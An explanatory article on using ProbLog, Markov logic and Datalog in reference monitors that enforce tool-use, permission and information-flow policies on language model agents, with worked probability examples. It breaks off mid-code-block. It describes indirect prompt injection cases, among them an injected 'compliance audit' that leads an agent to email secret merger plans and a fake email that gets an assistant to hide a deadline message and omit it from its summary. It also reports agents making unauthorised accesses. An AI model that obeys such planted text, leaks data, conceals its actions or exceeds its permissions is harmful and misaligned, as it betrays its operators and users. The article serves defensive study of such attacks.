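# Can probabilistic logic languages express and enforce policies for language model agents?

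## What do operators want to forbid, and why bring in probability?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. The model receives the task and a list of functions, then outputs a tool call, which is a request to run one of those functions with given arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model returns a final answer. Whoever deploys the agent (its operator) usually wants a policy, a set of rules for which tool calls may run in which circumstances.

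Most policy languages are deterministic, meaning a condition either holds or does not. Probabilistic logic languages such as ProbLog and Markov logic combine rules with uncertain facts, then use a calculation called weighted model counting to find the probability of a conclusion, such as that a particular email breaks the policy. They are relevant to agents because some of what operators want to forbid depends on what a text means, and software can misjudge that.

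*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an assistant that reads an employee's files and sends email. The user wants a summary of a document from an outside vendor, but the document contains a line telling its reader to ignore earlier instructions and send internal data to a stranger's address. The agent may treat that line as an instruction, open an internal file and email it out. This is indirect prompt injection, a form of prompt injection in which the attacker never talks to the agent and only plants text where the agent will read it.

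In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how a language model works: it only predicts the next token of one long text, which contains both the operator's instructions and the vendor's document. A database engine, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart, so programmers can fix the older attack called SQL injection. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

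Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. An attack generally counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and left no trace of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which tool call to aim for, so these rates overstate what an ordinary attacker would manage per attempt, though an ordinary attacker can also send many emails.

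Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that emails contracts to a vendor and mistakenly includes confidential data the vendor has no right to see.

Writing a rule into the agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, because the rule is then more text in the same input. Palumbo and colleagues told a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, not to leak data, then gave it a document with an injected "compliance audit". The model emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. When a program outside the model checked each call, no data leaked in any trial. Five trials with one weak model are too few to show how often such leaks happen, but they show why operators look for ways to enforce rules outside the agent's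 instructions.

### Three kinds of policy

Some policies govern which tools an agent may use, in what order and after which preliminary steps. An airline may require its agent to authenticate the customer before cancelling a booking. A software company may forbid its coding agent to publish code until a security scan has passed. Palumbo and colleagues enforce a rule of this sort, which requires the scan to come after every edit it is supposed to cover. Otherwise an agent could scan clean code, change it and publish the result. Enforcing a tool-use policy therefore often requires the history of the session as well as the current call.

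Permission policies set who may take or approve an action. For example, a policy may allow only a manager to approve a refund, whatever the customer or the agent writes in the conversation. The same team tested a permission policy on a system of agents that consult drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy required each agent to have a user with the right role and a fresh approval for its own session. The agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials without enforcement, and none with it.

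Information-flow policies limit where data may go. For example, a policy may forbid sending secret data to outside recipients. Operators can tell very little from the tool call alone. An email to a vendor is harmless if its body came from a public brochure and a leak if the body came from a salary file, but the agent calls `send_email` in both cases. The policy therefore has to refer to provenance, the record of which earlier documents, messages and results influenced the present action. A common way to track provenance is taint, a label that marks data as coming from, or influenced by, an untrusted or sensitive source. Anything the agent makes from that data also gets the label.

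Real tasks mix the three. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must send the public fields of a private report to a colleague, Alice, at her address in the company directory, at most once. Labelling the extract "public" deals with secrecy but doesn't stop the agent from sending the extract to someone else or sending it twice.

### The reference monitor

The program outside the model is a reference monitor, an old idea from computer security. It checks every tool call against the policy before the call runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe its work as a cycle. Suppose the system is in state *s*, which records what the agent has read and done so far, and the agent issues tool call *t*. The monitor intercepts *t*, works out the state *s′* that the call would produce, and evaluates the policy on *s′*. If the policy allows the call, the tool runs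 and *s′* becomes the current state, so the next check takes this call into account. If the policy blocks it, the state stays at *s*, and the agent receives an explanation and can try something else. The check does not depend on why the model produced the call, so it is the same for an injected instruction, a misunderstanding or a malicious user.

Its guarantee depends on two conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation and faithful observation.

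Complete mediation means that every relevant call passes through the monitor. If the agent's code can open a network connection that bypasses the monitor, the monitor cannot enforce the policy there. Achieving complete mediation is mostly an engineering problem. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), for example, the monitor is the only route between the model and the server that runs the tools. It also runs as a separate process so that the agent cannot alter the rules.

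Faithful observation means that the facts supplied to the policy are true, which is harder to ensure. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that if someone has tampered with the directory, it can return a false address for Alice, and the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still let the report go there. Provenance is difficult to track even when no source has been tampered with, because nobody can see which parts of its input a model used. Palumbo and colleagues cautiously record each message from the model as depending on everything in the history that the model received. This catches leaks but also blocks some harmless calls. *Kairos* (2026) draws the general conclusion that when a monitor can only approximate provenance, a yes-or-no verdict has to err towards either refusing legitimate work or allowing attacks.

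The two conditions also leave the policy itself untouched. If the operator forgot a rule, the monitor cannot supply it.

### Rules, facts and what counts as false

Many formal policies use Datalog, a rule language that derives new facts from given ones. Three lines, adapted from the example of Palumbo and colleagues, are enough for a simple information-flow policy:

```
secret(E) :- sensitive(E).
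secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A)   :- external_send(A), secret(A), not approved(A).
```

The names in lower case are predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of particular things. Capital letters are variables and can stand for anything. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The top line makes an item secret if it is sensitive, and the next makes an item secret if it depends on something secret. This second rule is recursive because it uses `secret` to define `secret`, so it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. The last line denies an action that sends something outside the company, carries secret material and has no approval.

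Now suppose the assistant has summarised a sensitive file and is about to email the summary to a vendor. The monitor supplies four facts:

```
sensitive(file1).
depends_on(summary1, file1).
depends_on(email1, summary1).
external_send(email1).
```

The rules use these facts to derive `secret(file1)`, then `secret(summary1)`, then `secret(email1)`. Datalog treats anything that is neither given nor derivable as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. The facts include no approval, so `approved(email1)` is false and `not approved(email1)` is true. The rules therefore derive `deny(email1)`, and the monitor blocks the email. They would not have derived the denial if the facts had included a manager's approval.

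Given a finite set of facts, this procedure always ends and always gives the same answer, as long as no predicate depends on its own negation (called stratified negation). A monitor that has to decide before each call needs both properties.

The closed-world assumption can also cause unsafe mistakes. If the approval is missing, the monitor blocks the email, which is the safe mistake. But if `sensitive(file1)` is missing because nobody labelled the file, the monitor treats the file as not sensitive and lets the email go out. The policy can therefore be no more reliable than the process that decides which files are sensitive.

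### What a program can check and what it has to judge

Some predicates are easy to decide. A few lines of code can compare the recipient's domain with the company's, test whether a refund exceeds 500 dollars, or count how many times the agent has sent a report. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python functions of this kind, which read the arguments of the tool call and the contents of a database. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) covers only policies with objective criteria, such as whether an order is eligible for cancellation.

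Other predicates are semantic. Their truth depends on meaning, so a classifier or a language model has to judge it. The standard example is "contains personal data". Palumbo and colleagues give a subtler example in which an agent answers questions about a man called Alex on behalf of his manager. The policy allows the reply to state when Alex is free but not why he is busy. A first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. A Datalog rule called a language model, which judged that the draft gave reasons, so the monitor blocked it. A second draft with only the days and times went through. A list of forbidden words could not make this judgment reliably. The language model can also make mistakes, and missing even one appointment would breach Alex's privacy. Palumbo and colleagues therefore call the check "inherently probabilistic".

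Whether a predicate is exact or semantic depends on what the monitor can read, not on the wording of the rule. `sensitive(file1)` is exact if a records office has stamped the file "secret" and the monitor reads the stamp, but semantic if the file is an unlabelled spreadsheet. An operator can sometimes make a semantic predicate exact by redesigning the system. For example, whether a customer consented is a semantic question when the consent is somewhere in a chat, so *Verifiable Agent Insurance* adds a tool that obtains permission as a structured record, which a program can look up. Such a redesign is often the best remedy, but it has limits. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) sorts the requirements in agent benchmarks by whether code can enforce them, and finds some that it probably cannot.

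A classifier may give a probability of 0.45 that a message is confidential, but a deterministic language needs true or false. The usual solution is to count anything above 0.5 as true. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show that this cut-off can allow a call that probably violates the policy. In their example, a policy forbids calls to an outside service if the content depends on any message about a certain company. The content of one call depends on two messages that discuss the company indirectly, through a project's code name. A classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25, so both count as false and the call goes through. Yet if the two are independent, the probability that at least one concerns the company is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or about 0.59.

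Lowering the cut-off helps in this instance but not in general, because the right value depends on how many uncertain facts a call rests on. Ten independent messages at 0.1 each give a combined probability of about 0.65. A cut-off low enough to catch them would also block every call that depended on a single message at 0.1. The operator presumably cares about the risk of the whole action, which a cut-off on each fact does not control. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues, whose monitor (FORGE) is deterministic, list probabilistic rules among their future extensions.

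But a semantic predicate raises a serious worry, because it makes the monitor rely on a fallible model to interpret text that an attacker may have written. Monitors were appealing because they avoided this. Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that attackers cannot influence how often their classifiers fail. A classifier with a cut-off has the same problem, so probability does not cause it, but a precise-looking number may make it easier to forget.

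The question, then, is whether probabilistic logic languages can express and enforce policies for agents, and whether they do it better than deterministic rules. "Express" has two senses here. In the weaker sense, a language expresses a policy if someone can write the policy down in it. By that standard the ban on emailing personal data to outsiders needs no probability at all:

```
deny(A) :- external_send(A), contains_personal_data(A).
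```

In the stronger sense, a monitor must also be able to enforce the written policy using facts it can obtain. Plain Datalog enforces this line only as well as some other component determines `contains_personal_data`, and it cannot include that component's uncertainty in its verdict. The case for probabilistic languages is mainly about enforcement, and it holds only if the classifier's 0.45 corresponds to a real frequency, the rules combine such numbers correctly, and the calculation finishes before the email has to be sent.

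## How do these languages turn rules into a probability?

ProbLog, a language maintained at KU Leuven, uses rules much like the Datalog rules above and adds probabilities to the facts. A fact is true unless it has a probability and a double colon in front of it. For example, `0.9::sensitive(a)` means that file `a` is sensitive with probability 0.9.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. An employee asks an agent to redact `a.txt`, combine what is left with `b.txt` and send the result to an outside vendor. A classifier estimates that `a.txt` is sensitive with probability 0.9 and `b.txt` with probability 0.2. Going by its past record, the redaction tool misses something one time in ten. Slightly shortened, the program is:

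```
0.9::sensitive(a).
0.2::sensitive(b).
0.1::redact_fail.

sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(redacted).
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(b).

query(sensitive(merged)).
```

The redacted copy is still sensitive if `a` was sensitive and the redaction failed. The merged file is sensitive if either of its parts is. The last line is a query for the probability that the merged file, which the agent is about to send, is sensitive.

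### Adding up worlds

ProbLog defines the probability of a query using the distribution semantics, which Taisuke Sato published in 1995. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) explains the method. Each probabilistic fact is either included or left out, and the rules then run on the included facts as in an ordinary logic program. This produces a possible world, in which every statement is either true or false. The world's probability is the product of *p* for each included fact and 1 − *p* for each fact left out, where *p* is that fact's probability. The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of all worlds in which the rules derive it.

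Three uncertain facts make eight worlds:

| `a` sensitive | `b` sensitive | Redaction fails | Probability of the world | Merged file sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 | yes |
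| no | yes | no | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 | no |

The probabilities of the five worlds with a sensitive merged file add up to 0.272. The monitor can compare this total with a risk threshold, the probability of violation above which it blocks a tool call. It would block the email at a threshold of 0.25 and allow it at 0.3.

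There is a shorter way to the same number. The merged file can be sensitive because of `a`, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or because of `b`, with probability 0.2. Adding these gives 0.29, which is too much, because the sum counts the worlds where both reasons apply twice. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the answer is:

(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

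The correction is easy for two derivations but hard for hundreds that share facts. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) calls this the disjoint-sum problem. PRISM, an older language, avoids it by requiring programmers to write rules whose derivations never overlap. That would be awkward for information-flow policies, since a file can easily be sensitive for two reasons at once.

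Inside each world the logic is ordinary, including the closed-world assumption that anything not stated or derivable is false. Leaving out the line for an unlabelled file therefore gives it a probability of 0, so an operator who is unsure about a file has to write a number for it.

Negation is also evaluated separately in each world. If it is uncertain whether a message counts as a manager's approval, `not approved(A)` is true in the worlds without the approval and false in the others. ProbLog only requires that every selection of facts make each statement either true or false, and stratified negation is enough to ensure this.

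The multiplication is correct only if the facts are independent, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues doubt that they usually are in an agent's environment.

### Probabilities on rules

A programmer can also put a number on a rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use ProbLog to steer a learning agent away from dangerous actions. In their driving example, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9:

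```
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), accelerate.
```

If the camera reports an obstacle with probability 0.8, accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28.

According to ProbLog's documentation page *Semantics of Rules with Probabilities*, the number on a rule is shorthand for a hidden probabilistic fact that the system adds to the rule's conditions. Each instance of the rule gets its own independent hidden fact, which is easy to overlook and can change the resulting probability a good deal.

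In the file program, `redact_fail` has no argument, so in any given world the redaction tool either works on all files or fails on all of them. If the agent redacts two files that are certainly sensitive and sends both, the probability of a leak is 0.1. If the operator writes `0.1::redact_fail(F)` instead, the tool can fail on each file independently, and the probability of at least one leak rises to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The version without an argument suits a tool that fails in the same way on every file, such as one that never recognises Norwegian phone numbers, while the per-file version suits a tool that makes scattered mistakes.

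Extra variables are another trap. Suppose an operator writes:

```
0.1::exposed(F) :- opened(F, Time).
```

A file that the agent opened three times matches the rule three times, so it gets three hidden facts, and its probability of exposure becomes 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. This is correct if each opening adds an independent risk. If the operator meant that an opened file has a 10% chance of exposure however often the agent opens it, the program overstates the risk. The documentation describes the same problem with coloured balls used in several games, and solves it with an intermediate rule that drops the unused variable. Here, that rule would define a predicate such as `opened_at_all(F)`.

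For cases with several exclusive options, ProbLog has annotated disjunctions:

```
0.7::public(F); 0.2::internal(F); 0.1::secret(F) :- file(F).
```

Every file gets exactly one of the three labels, so the labels' contributions can be added. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent moves left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.2 and down otherwise. There is a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and one on the right with probability 0.1. The agent cannot go both left and right at once, so the probability of a crash is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.5.

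### Taking evidence into account

Sometimes an operator learns how things turned out and wants to reason backwards. Suppose a reviewer opens the merged file and finds customers' addresses in it. Adding one line tells ProbLog so:

```
evidence(sensitive(merged), true).
```

ProbLog then discards the worlds that conflict with the evidence and rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1. The probability of a query *q* given evidence *e* is the ordinary conditional probability, P(*q* and *e*) / P(*e*).

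In the file example, five worlds remain, with a total of 0.272. File `b` is sensitive in worlds that add up to 0.2, so its probability of being sensitive is now 0.2/0.272, or about 0.74. The worlds in which the redaction failed add up to 0.092, which gives about 0.34. The reviewer should therefore look at `b.txt` first, even though the classifier thought it much less likely to be sensitive than `a.txt`. (The two numbers add up to more than 1 because both things may have happened.)

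Evidence can also make independent facts dependent. ProbLog's *Tossing coins* tutorial has two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. Given evidence that they did not both land heads, ProbLog lowers these probabilities to about 0.29 and 0.43. If one coin is then found to have landed heads, the other must have landed tails. The first version of ProbLog could not handle evidence about arbitrary statements. Fierens and colleagues added this in ProbLog2.

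### The same sum as a count

Three uncertain facts make eight possible worlds, which fit in a table, but thirty make more than a billion. ProbLog2 therefore turns the question into weighted model counting, for which good programs already existed, instead of listing every world.

A model of a logical formula is an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the formula true. Model counting computes the number of models. Weighted model counting gives each assignment a weight and adds up the weights of the models.

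To get from the rules to a formula, Fierens and colleagues replace "if" with "if and only if". Writing *a* and *b* for the two sensitive files and *f* for a failed redaction, the file program becomes:

```
redacted  if and only if  (a and f)
merged    if and only if  (redacted or b)
merged
```

The "only if" half replaces the closed-world assumption, since it makes the merged file clean unless one of the rules implies otherwise. The last line states the condition being queried. Each variable then gets two weights, one for true and one for false. These are 0.9 and 0.1 for *a*, 0.2 and 0.8 for *b*, and 0.1 and 0.9 for *f*. Both weights are 1 for `redacted` and `merged`, because the formula fixes their values once *a*, *b* and *f* have theirs. The weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of the values it gives the variables.

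Five assignments satisfy all three lines, so the plain model count is 5. They are the "yes" rows of the table, and their weights add up to 0.272.

This translation goes wrong when rules form a loop. Suppose two folders synchronise with each other, and a rule makes each sensitive if the other is. Datalog would not conclude that either is sensitive without some outside reason. But "X is sensitive if and only if Y is" is also true when both are sensitive only because of each other, so a count would include worlds that cannot happen. Fierens and colleagues show the same error with two friends who influence each other to smoke. ProbLog2 removes it by rewriting the rules before the translation, often with additional variables, so that no statement can support itself. Agent policies need this step because provenance rules are recursive and data sometimes flows in loops.

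### Decision diagrams and circuits

A computer can do the count efficiently if it first puts the formula into a suitable shape, which is called compilation. One such shape is a binary decision diagram, which asks about one fact at a time:

```
Is b sensitive?
  yes (0.2) -> leak
  no  (0.8) -> Is a sensitive?
                 yes (0.9) -> Did the redaction fail?
                                yes (0.1) -> leak
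                                no  (0.9) -> no leak
                 no  (0.1) -> no leak
```

*A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (2012) explains how to calculate a probability from such a diagram. An ending has value 1 if the query is true there and 0 if it is false. The value of each question is the average of its branches' values, weighted by their probabilities. The question about redaction has value 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The question about `a` has value 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09. The question about `b` has value 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.272. Real diagrams also merge identical parts, so a part that many branches share needs only one calculation.

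ProbLog2 can also compile to a more general kind of circuit called deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. It consists of "and" gates and "or" gates. No two inputs of an "or" gate can be true at once (determinism), and the inputs of an "and" gate cannot share variables (decomposability). These restrictions let the program replace every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication.

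For the merged file, a suitable circuit is "*b*, or else (not *b*, and *a*, and *f*)", which gives 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.272, as before. The more obvious formula "*b*, or (*a* and *f*)" breaks determinism, because both parts can be true, and it would give the wrong answer of 0.29. An "and" gate that received *a* twice would break decomposability and return 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, though the probability of "*a* and *a*" is 0.9. A table in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) lists which forms allow efficient counting, and neither property is enough without the other. With both, counting takes time proportional to the size of the circuit (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025, *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*). The difficulty moves to the compilation, which can produce very large circuits.

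A compiled circuit does not depend on the probabilities. If a better classifier lowers the estimate for `b.txt` from 0.2 to 0.05, the circuit stays the same and the answer becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.09), or about 0.136. Yang and colleagues therefore compile their safety rules once and reuse the circuit in every situation the agent meets. A monitor for a tool-using agent can only partly reuse its circuit, because each new tool call may add files and dependencies that the old circuit does not include.

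### Probabilistic Datalog, Scallop and DeepProbLog

Most probabilistic versions of Datalog give probabilities the same meaning as ProbLog does, including the assumption of independence. The main difference is that ProbLog extends Prolog, a full programming language whose programs, unlike Datalog's, may run forever.

Scallop is a Datalog-based language for combining rules with neural networks. To save time, it can keep only the *k* most probable derivations of a conclusion. With *k* = 1, it would keep only the derivation through `b.txt` in the file example and report 0.2 instead of 0.272. If the rules contain no negation, leaving out derivations can lower the result but never raise it, so a monitor that used this shortcut could underestimate risk.

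DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities of facts and trains the network through the rules. This works because the final probability consists of sums and products, so it has a derivative. In the file example, a small increase in the probability for `b.txt` raises the risk by 0.91 times that increase. If someone later labels the merged file as harmless, training can use such derivatives to calculate how much to adjust the estimate for each original file, even though nobody labelled those files.

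### Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, put the numbers on the rules instead of the facts. In ordinary logic, a world that breaks even one rule is impossible. In a Markov logic network it is merely less probable, and the weight of the rule determines how much less. The probability of a world is:

P(world) = exp(Σ *wᵢ* × *nᵢ*) / *Z*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number of instances of that rule that are true in the world. An instance is the rule with particular objects in place of its variables. The sum runs over all rules, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. *Z* is the total of these exponentials over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

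Consider a policy with two weighted formulas about a tool call A:

```
 2   untrusted(A) and secret(A) implies deny(A)
-1   deny(A)
```

The weight of 2 favours denying calls that both came under untrusted influence and carry secret data. The weight of −1 makes denial the less likely outcome otherwise. For a call about which the monitor already knows whether the conditions hold, only two worlds need comparing:

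| Situation | Outcome | Total weight | exp(total weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | deny | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2.718 |
| Both conditions hold | allow | 0 | 1 |
| One condition fails | deny | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2.718 |
| One condition fails | allow | 2 | 7.389 |

When both conditions hold, the probability of denial is 2.718/(2.718 + 1), or 0.731. When one fails, it is 2.718/(2.718 + 7.389), or 0.269.

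In the bottom two rows, the rule about untrusted and secret calls contributes its 2 even though it doesn't apply to the call, because logic counts "P implies Q" as true whenever P is false. The 2 appears in both rows and cancels out, so only the −1 affects the probability.

Without the −1, the probability of denying a harmless call would be exactly 0.5. Unlike ProbLog, Markov logic does not treat a statement as false just because it can't be derived. A statement that no formula bears on has a probability of 0.5, so the policy author has to supply the default.

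Conditioning works as it does in ProbLog. Richardson and Domingos keep the worlds that agree with the evidence and divide by their total, as in the calculation above for the two conditions.

The probability also depends on how many instances of a rule apply. Suppose each secret file attached to an email is a separate reason to deny it, still with weight 2. One file gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1 in favour of denial and a probability of 0.731. Two files give 3 and 0.953, and three give 5 and 0.993. That increase is reasonable here, but the number of instances can grow quickly. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression models* (2021) has a formula with two variables whose weight counts once for every pair of objects that satisfies it. An office with 20 files and 20 recipients may have 400 such pairs, so a weight tuned on a small test system can have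 a very different effect in a large one.

### Why a weight is not a probability

Richardson and Domingos interpret a formula's weight as its log odds, other things being equal. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a lone formula `deny(A)` with weight −1 has a probability of 0.269, which corresponds to log odds of −1.

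But other things are rarely equal, because formulas share predicates. Over all eight worlds of the small policy, with nothing known about the call, the probability of denial is about 0.319. It rises to 0.731 once both conditions hold, although the weight of −1 has not changed. The weight of 2 is no easier to interpret. By itself it would correspond to a probability of 0.881, which matches neither the probability that its implication is true (0.971) nor the probability of denial when the conditions hold (0.731).

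An operator who wants "deny with probability 0.9 if both conditions hold" therefore cannot convert 0.9 into a weight without considering every other formula. *Toward Markov Logic with Conditional Probabilities* (Fisseler, 2008) tried a direct conversion on three rules about catching colds, in a network of two people. One rule said that someone who has been in contact with a sick person catches the cold with probability 0.6. When the logarithms of the intended probabilities were used as weights, the resulting probability was below 0.04. Log odds, a more natural choice, would give about 0.003.

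Implication causes a further problem because it is also true whenever its condition is false, while people usually mean "if" as a conditional probability, which concerns only the cases where the condition holds. Fisseler trained two networks on a rule that susceptible people catch a cold with probability 0.1. The first network's training data made the implication true for one person in ten, and it gave susceptible people a 0.011 probability of a cold. The second network's data had colds in one in ten of the susceptible people, and it gave 0.0997.

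Richardson and Domingos recommend learning the weights. The person writing the rules specifies how often each formula should hold and treats these numbers as observed frequencies, and an algorithm finds weights that fit them. This can work well, but after someone adds a rule, the old weights may no longer produce the same probabilities.

Rules in Markov logic also change the probabilities of their own conditions. If nothing is known about a call, "untrusted and secret" has a probability of 0.25 with no formulas and about 0.109 with the two formulas of the small policy. The probability drops because worlds where both conditions hold must either break the rule or contain a denial, and either one lowers the world's weight. Writing the policy therefore makes a dangerous call seem less likely, even without evidence about the call. In ProbLog, by contrast, adding a rule for `deny` leaves the probability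 of `sensitive(a)` at 0.9 unless the operator also supplies evidence.

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses this influence in all directions to check whether text going into or out of a language model is unsafe. Several classifiers estimate probabilities for categories such as self-harm, and one estimates the probability that the text is unsafe overall. *R2-Guard* then multiplies the probability that the classifiers give to each world by the exponential of the summed weights of the rules that world satisfies. In the paper's example, this raises the probability that a prompt is unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63.

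Suppose the classifiers give 0.8 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with weight 2. The method then raises unsafe to 0.75 and lowers self-harm to 0.69, because the rule makes it less likely that a text is self-harm but not unsafe. These changes may well correct classifier mistakes. But the result depends on the weight, so even if the classifiers were perfectly calibrated, someone would have to test whether 75% of the texts that score 0.75 are unsafe.

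Some systems output a score instead of a probability. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) detect unusual images with rules such as "stop signs are red octagons". They leave out *Z*, which takes a lot of computation and is the same for every image, and use the sum of the weights as a score. This score can rank images from ordinary to strange, but an operator can't use it to block tool calls with more than a 5% risk of violation, because a score such as 3.2 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

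### Hard rules

Most policies contain some rules that should have no exceptions. In ProbLog, these rules are written without a probability and hold in every world, as if they had probability 1. In Markov logic, they need an infinite weight, which gives any world that breaks one a probability of zero. *Quantified Markov Logic Networks* (2018) calls such a rule a hard constraint.

A rule with a large finite weight can still be broken. If the rule in the small policy had a weight of 10 instead of 2, the monitor would still assign a probability of about 1 in 8,100 to allowing a call that is both untrusted and secret. Other formulas can also outweigh a soft rule. If the rule has its original weight of 2 and another department adds "urgent implies not deny" with weight 3, the probability of denying an urgent call that is untrusted and secret falls from 0.731 to 0.119.

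Richardson and Domingos regard this tolerance of contradictions as a strength, and it is one when the formulas describe the world. They collected 96 formulas about a university department from four volunteers. The formulas contradicted each other, which would have made them useless in ordinary logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. But an operator who forbids sending salary files to outsiders does not want many weaker preferences to outweigh the ban, so it should be a hard rule.

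Even a hard implication in Markov logic is weaker than the same rule in ProbLog. With infinite weight, "untrusted and secret implies deny" makes denial certain when both conditions hold. When either condition fails, the implication has no effect, and the probability of denial stays at 0.269. In ProbLog, `deny` is false when none of its rules apply. To get the same effect in Markov logic, the policy author has to write "if and only if" and include every ground for denial in one formula.

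Once that is done, the two languages can describe the same distribution. Fierens and colleagues prove that any ProbLog program with particular objects in place of its variables has an equivalent Markov logic network. The "if and only if" formula gets infinite weight. Each probabilistic fact with probability *p* gets the weight ln *p*, and its negation gets ln(1 − *p*). For `sensitive(a)`, the weights are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303. Adding the logarithms and then taking the exponential multiplies the original probabilities, so every world in the file example keeps its probability, and *Z* is 1.

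The choice between ProbLog and Markov logic therefore depends largely on what data an operator has. An operator can enter a classifier's estimate for a file or a redaction tool's failure rate directly into ProbLog. Markov logic makes more sense when the rules are only tendencies and the operator has enough labelled examples to learn their weights.

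## Which policies can be written in these languages?

The choice of language also depends on the policies it must express. FORGE, the deterministic monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, is a good baseline because its policies are written in ordinary Datalog and the team tested them on working agents. A probabilistic language that could not express those policies would be a worse choice than FORGE, however well it handled uncertainty.

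FORGE records a session as an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from an earlier event to a later one that may depend on it. The record is a graph rather than a list because several agents can work at once, and one agent's latest step may have been unable to influence another agent's call. Before a call runs, FORGE collects every event that leads to it, directly or through other events, and turns these into Datalog facts. It adds facts about the call's arguments and the authenticated user.

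The rules can then derive `allow` or `deny` for the call. If they derive both, `deny` overrides `allow`. If they derive only `allow`, the call runs, and if they derive neither, the operator's default applies. An operator can therefore start with a permissive default and add bans, or start with a strict one and add permissions.

### Order of tool calls

A simple precondition takes one line, such as `deny(A) :- needs_login(A), not authenticated(A)`. An ordering rule has to refer to the graph. This one, simplified from FORGE, blocks an agent from publishing code until a security scan has covered every edit:

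```
influenced_by(E, F) :- depends_on(E, F).
influenced_by(E, F) :- depends_on(E, G), influenced_by(G, F).

covered(E) :- scan_passed(S), influenced_by(S, E).
deny(A)    :- push(A), edit(E), not covered(E).
```

The first two lines define the transitive closure of `depends_on`, which links two events if a chain of dependencies of any length connects them. An edit counts as covered only if a later scan passed and the edit could have affected the scan's result.

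Palumbo and colleagues tried the full version on a coding agent in VS Code, which they asked to add a search function to a small web service. The agent wrote a database query that was open to SQL injection, but the unit tests passed and the agent tried to publish. FORGE blocked the call and returned a message that the edits needed a scan. The scan found the flaw, the agent repaired the query, and its next attempt to publish succeeded after all the required scans had passed. The policy doesn't mention SQL injection, so its value depends on how well the scanner detects flaws.

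Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write such policies as regular expressions instead. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` permits an email only after the agent has read the inbox, and the operator `||` lets the steps of two independent tasks interleave. The monitor permits a call if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. Regular expressions are more compact than Datalog for a fixed workflow, but Datalog is more convenient when a policy depends on which data influenced what.

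### Roles, approvals and delegation

The agents that consult drug labels belong to a system called MALADE. One rule expresses its requirement of a role and a fresh approval for each session:

```
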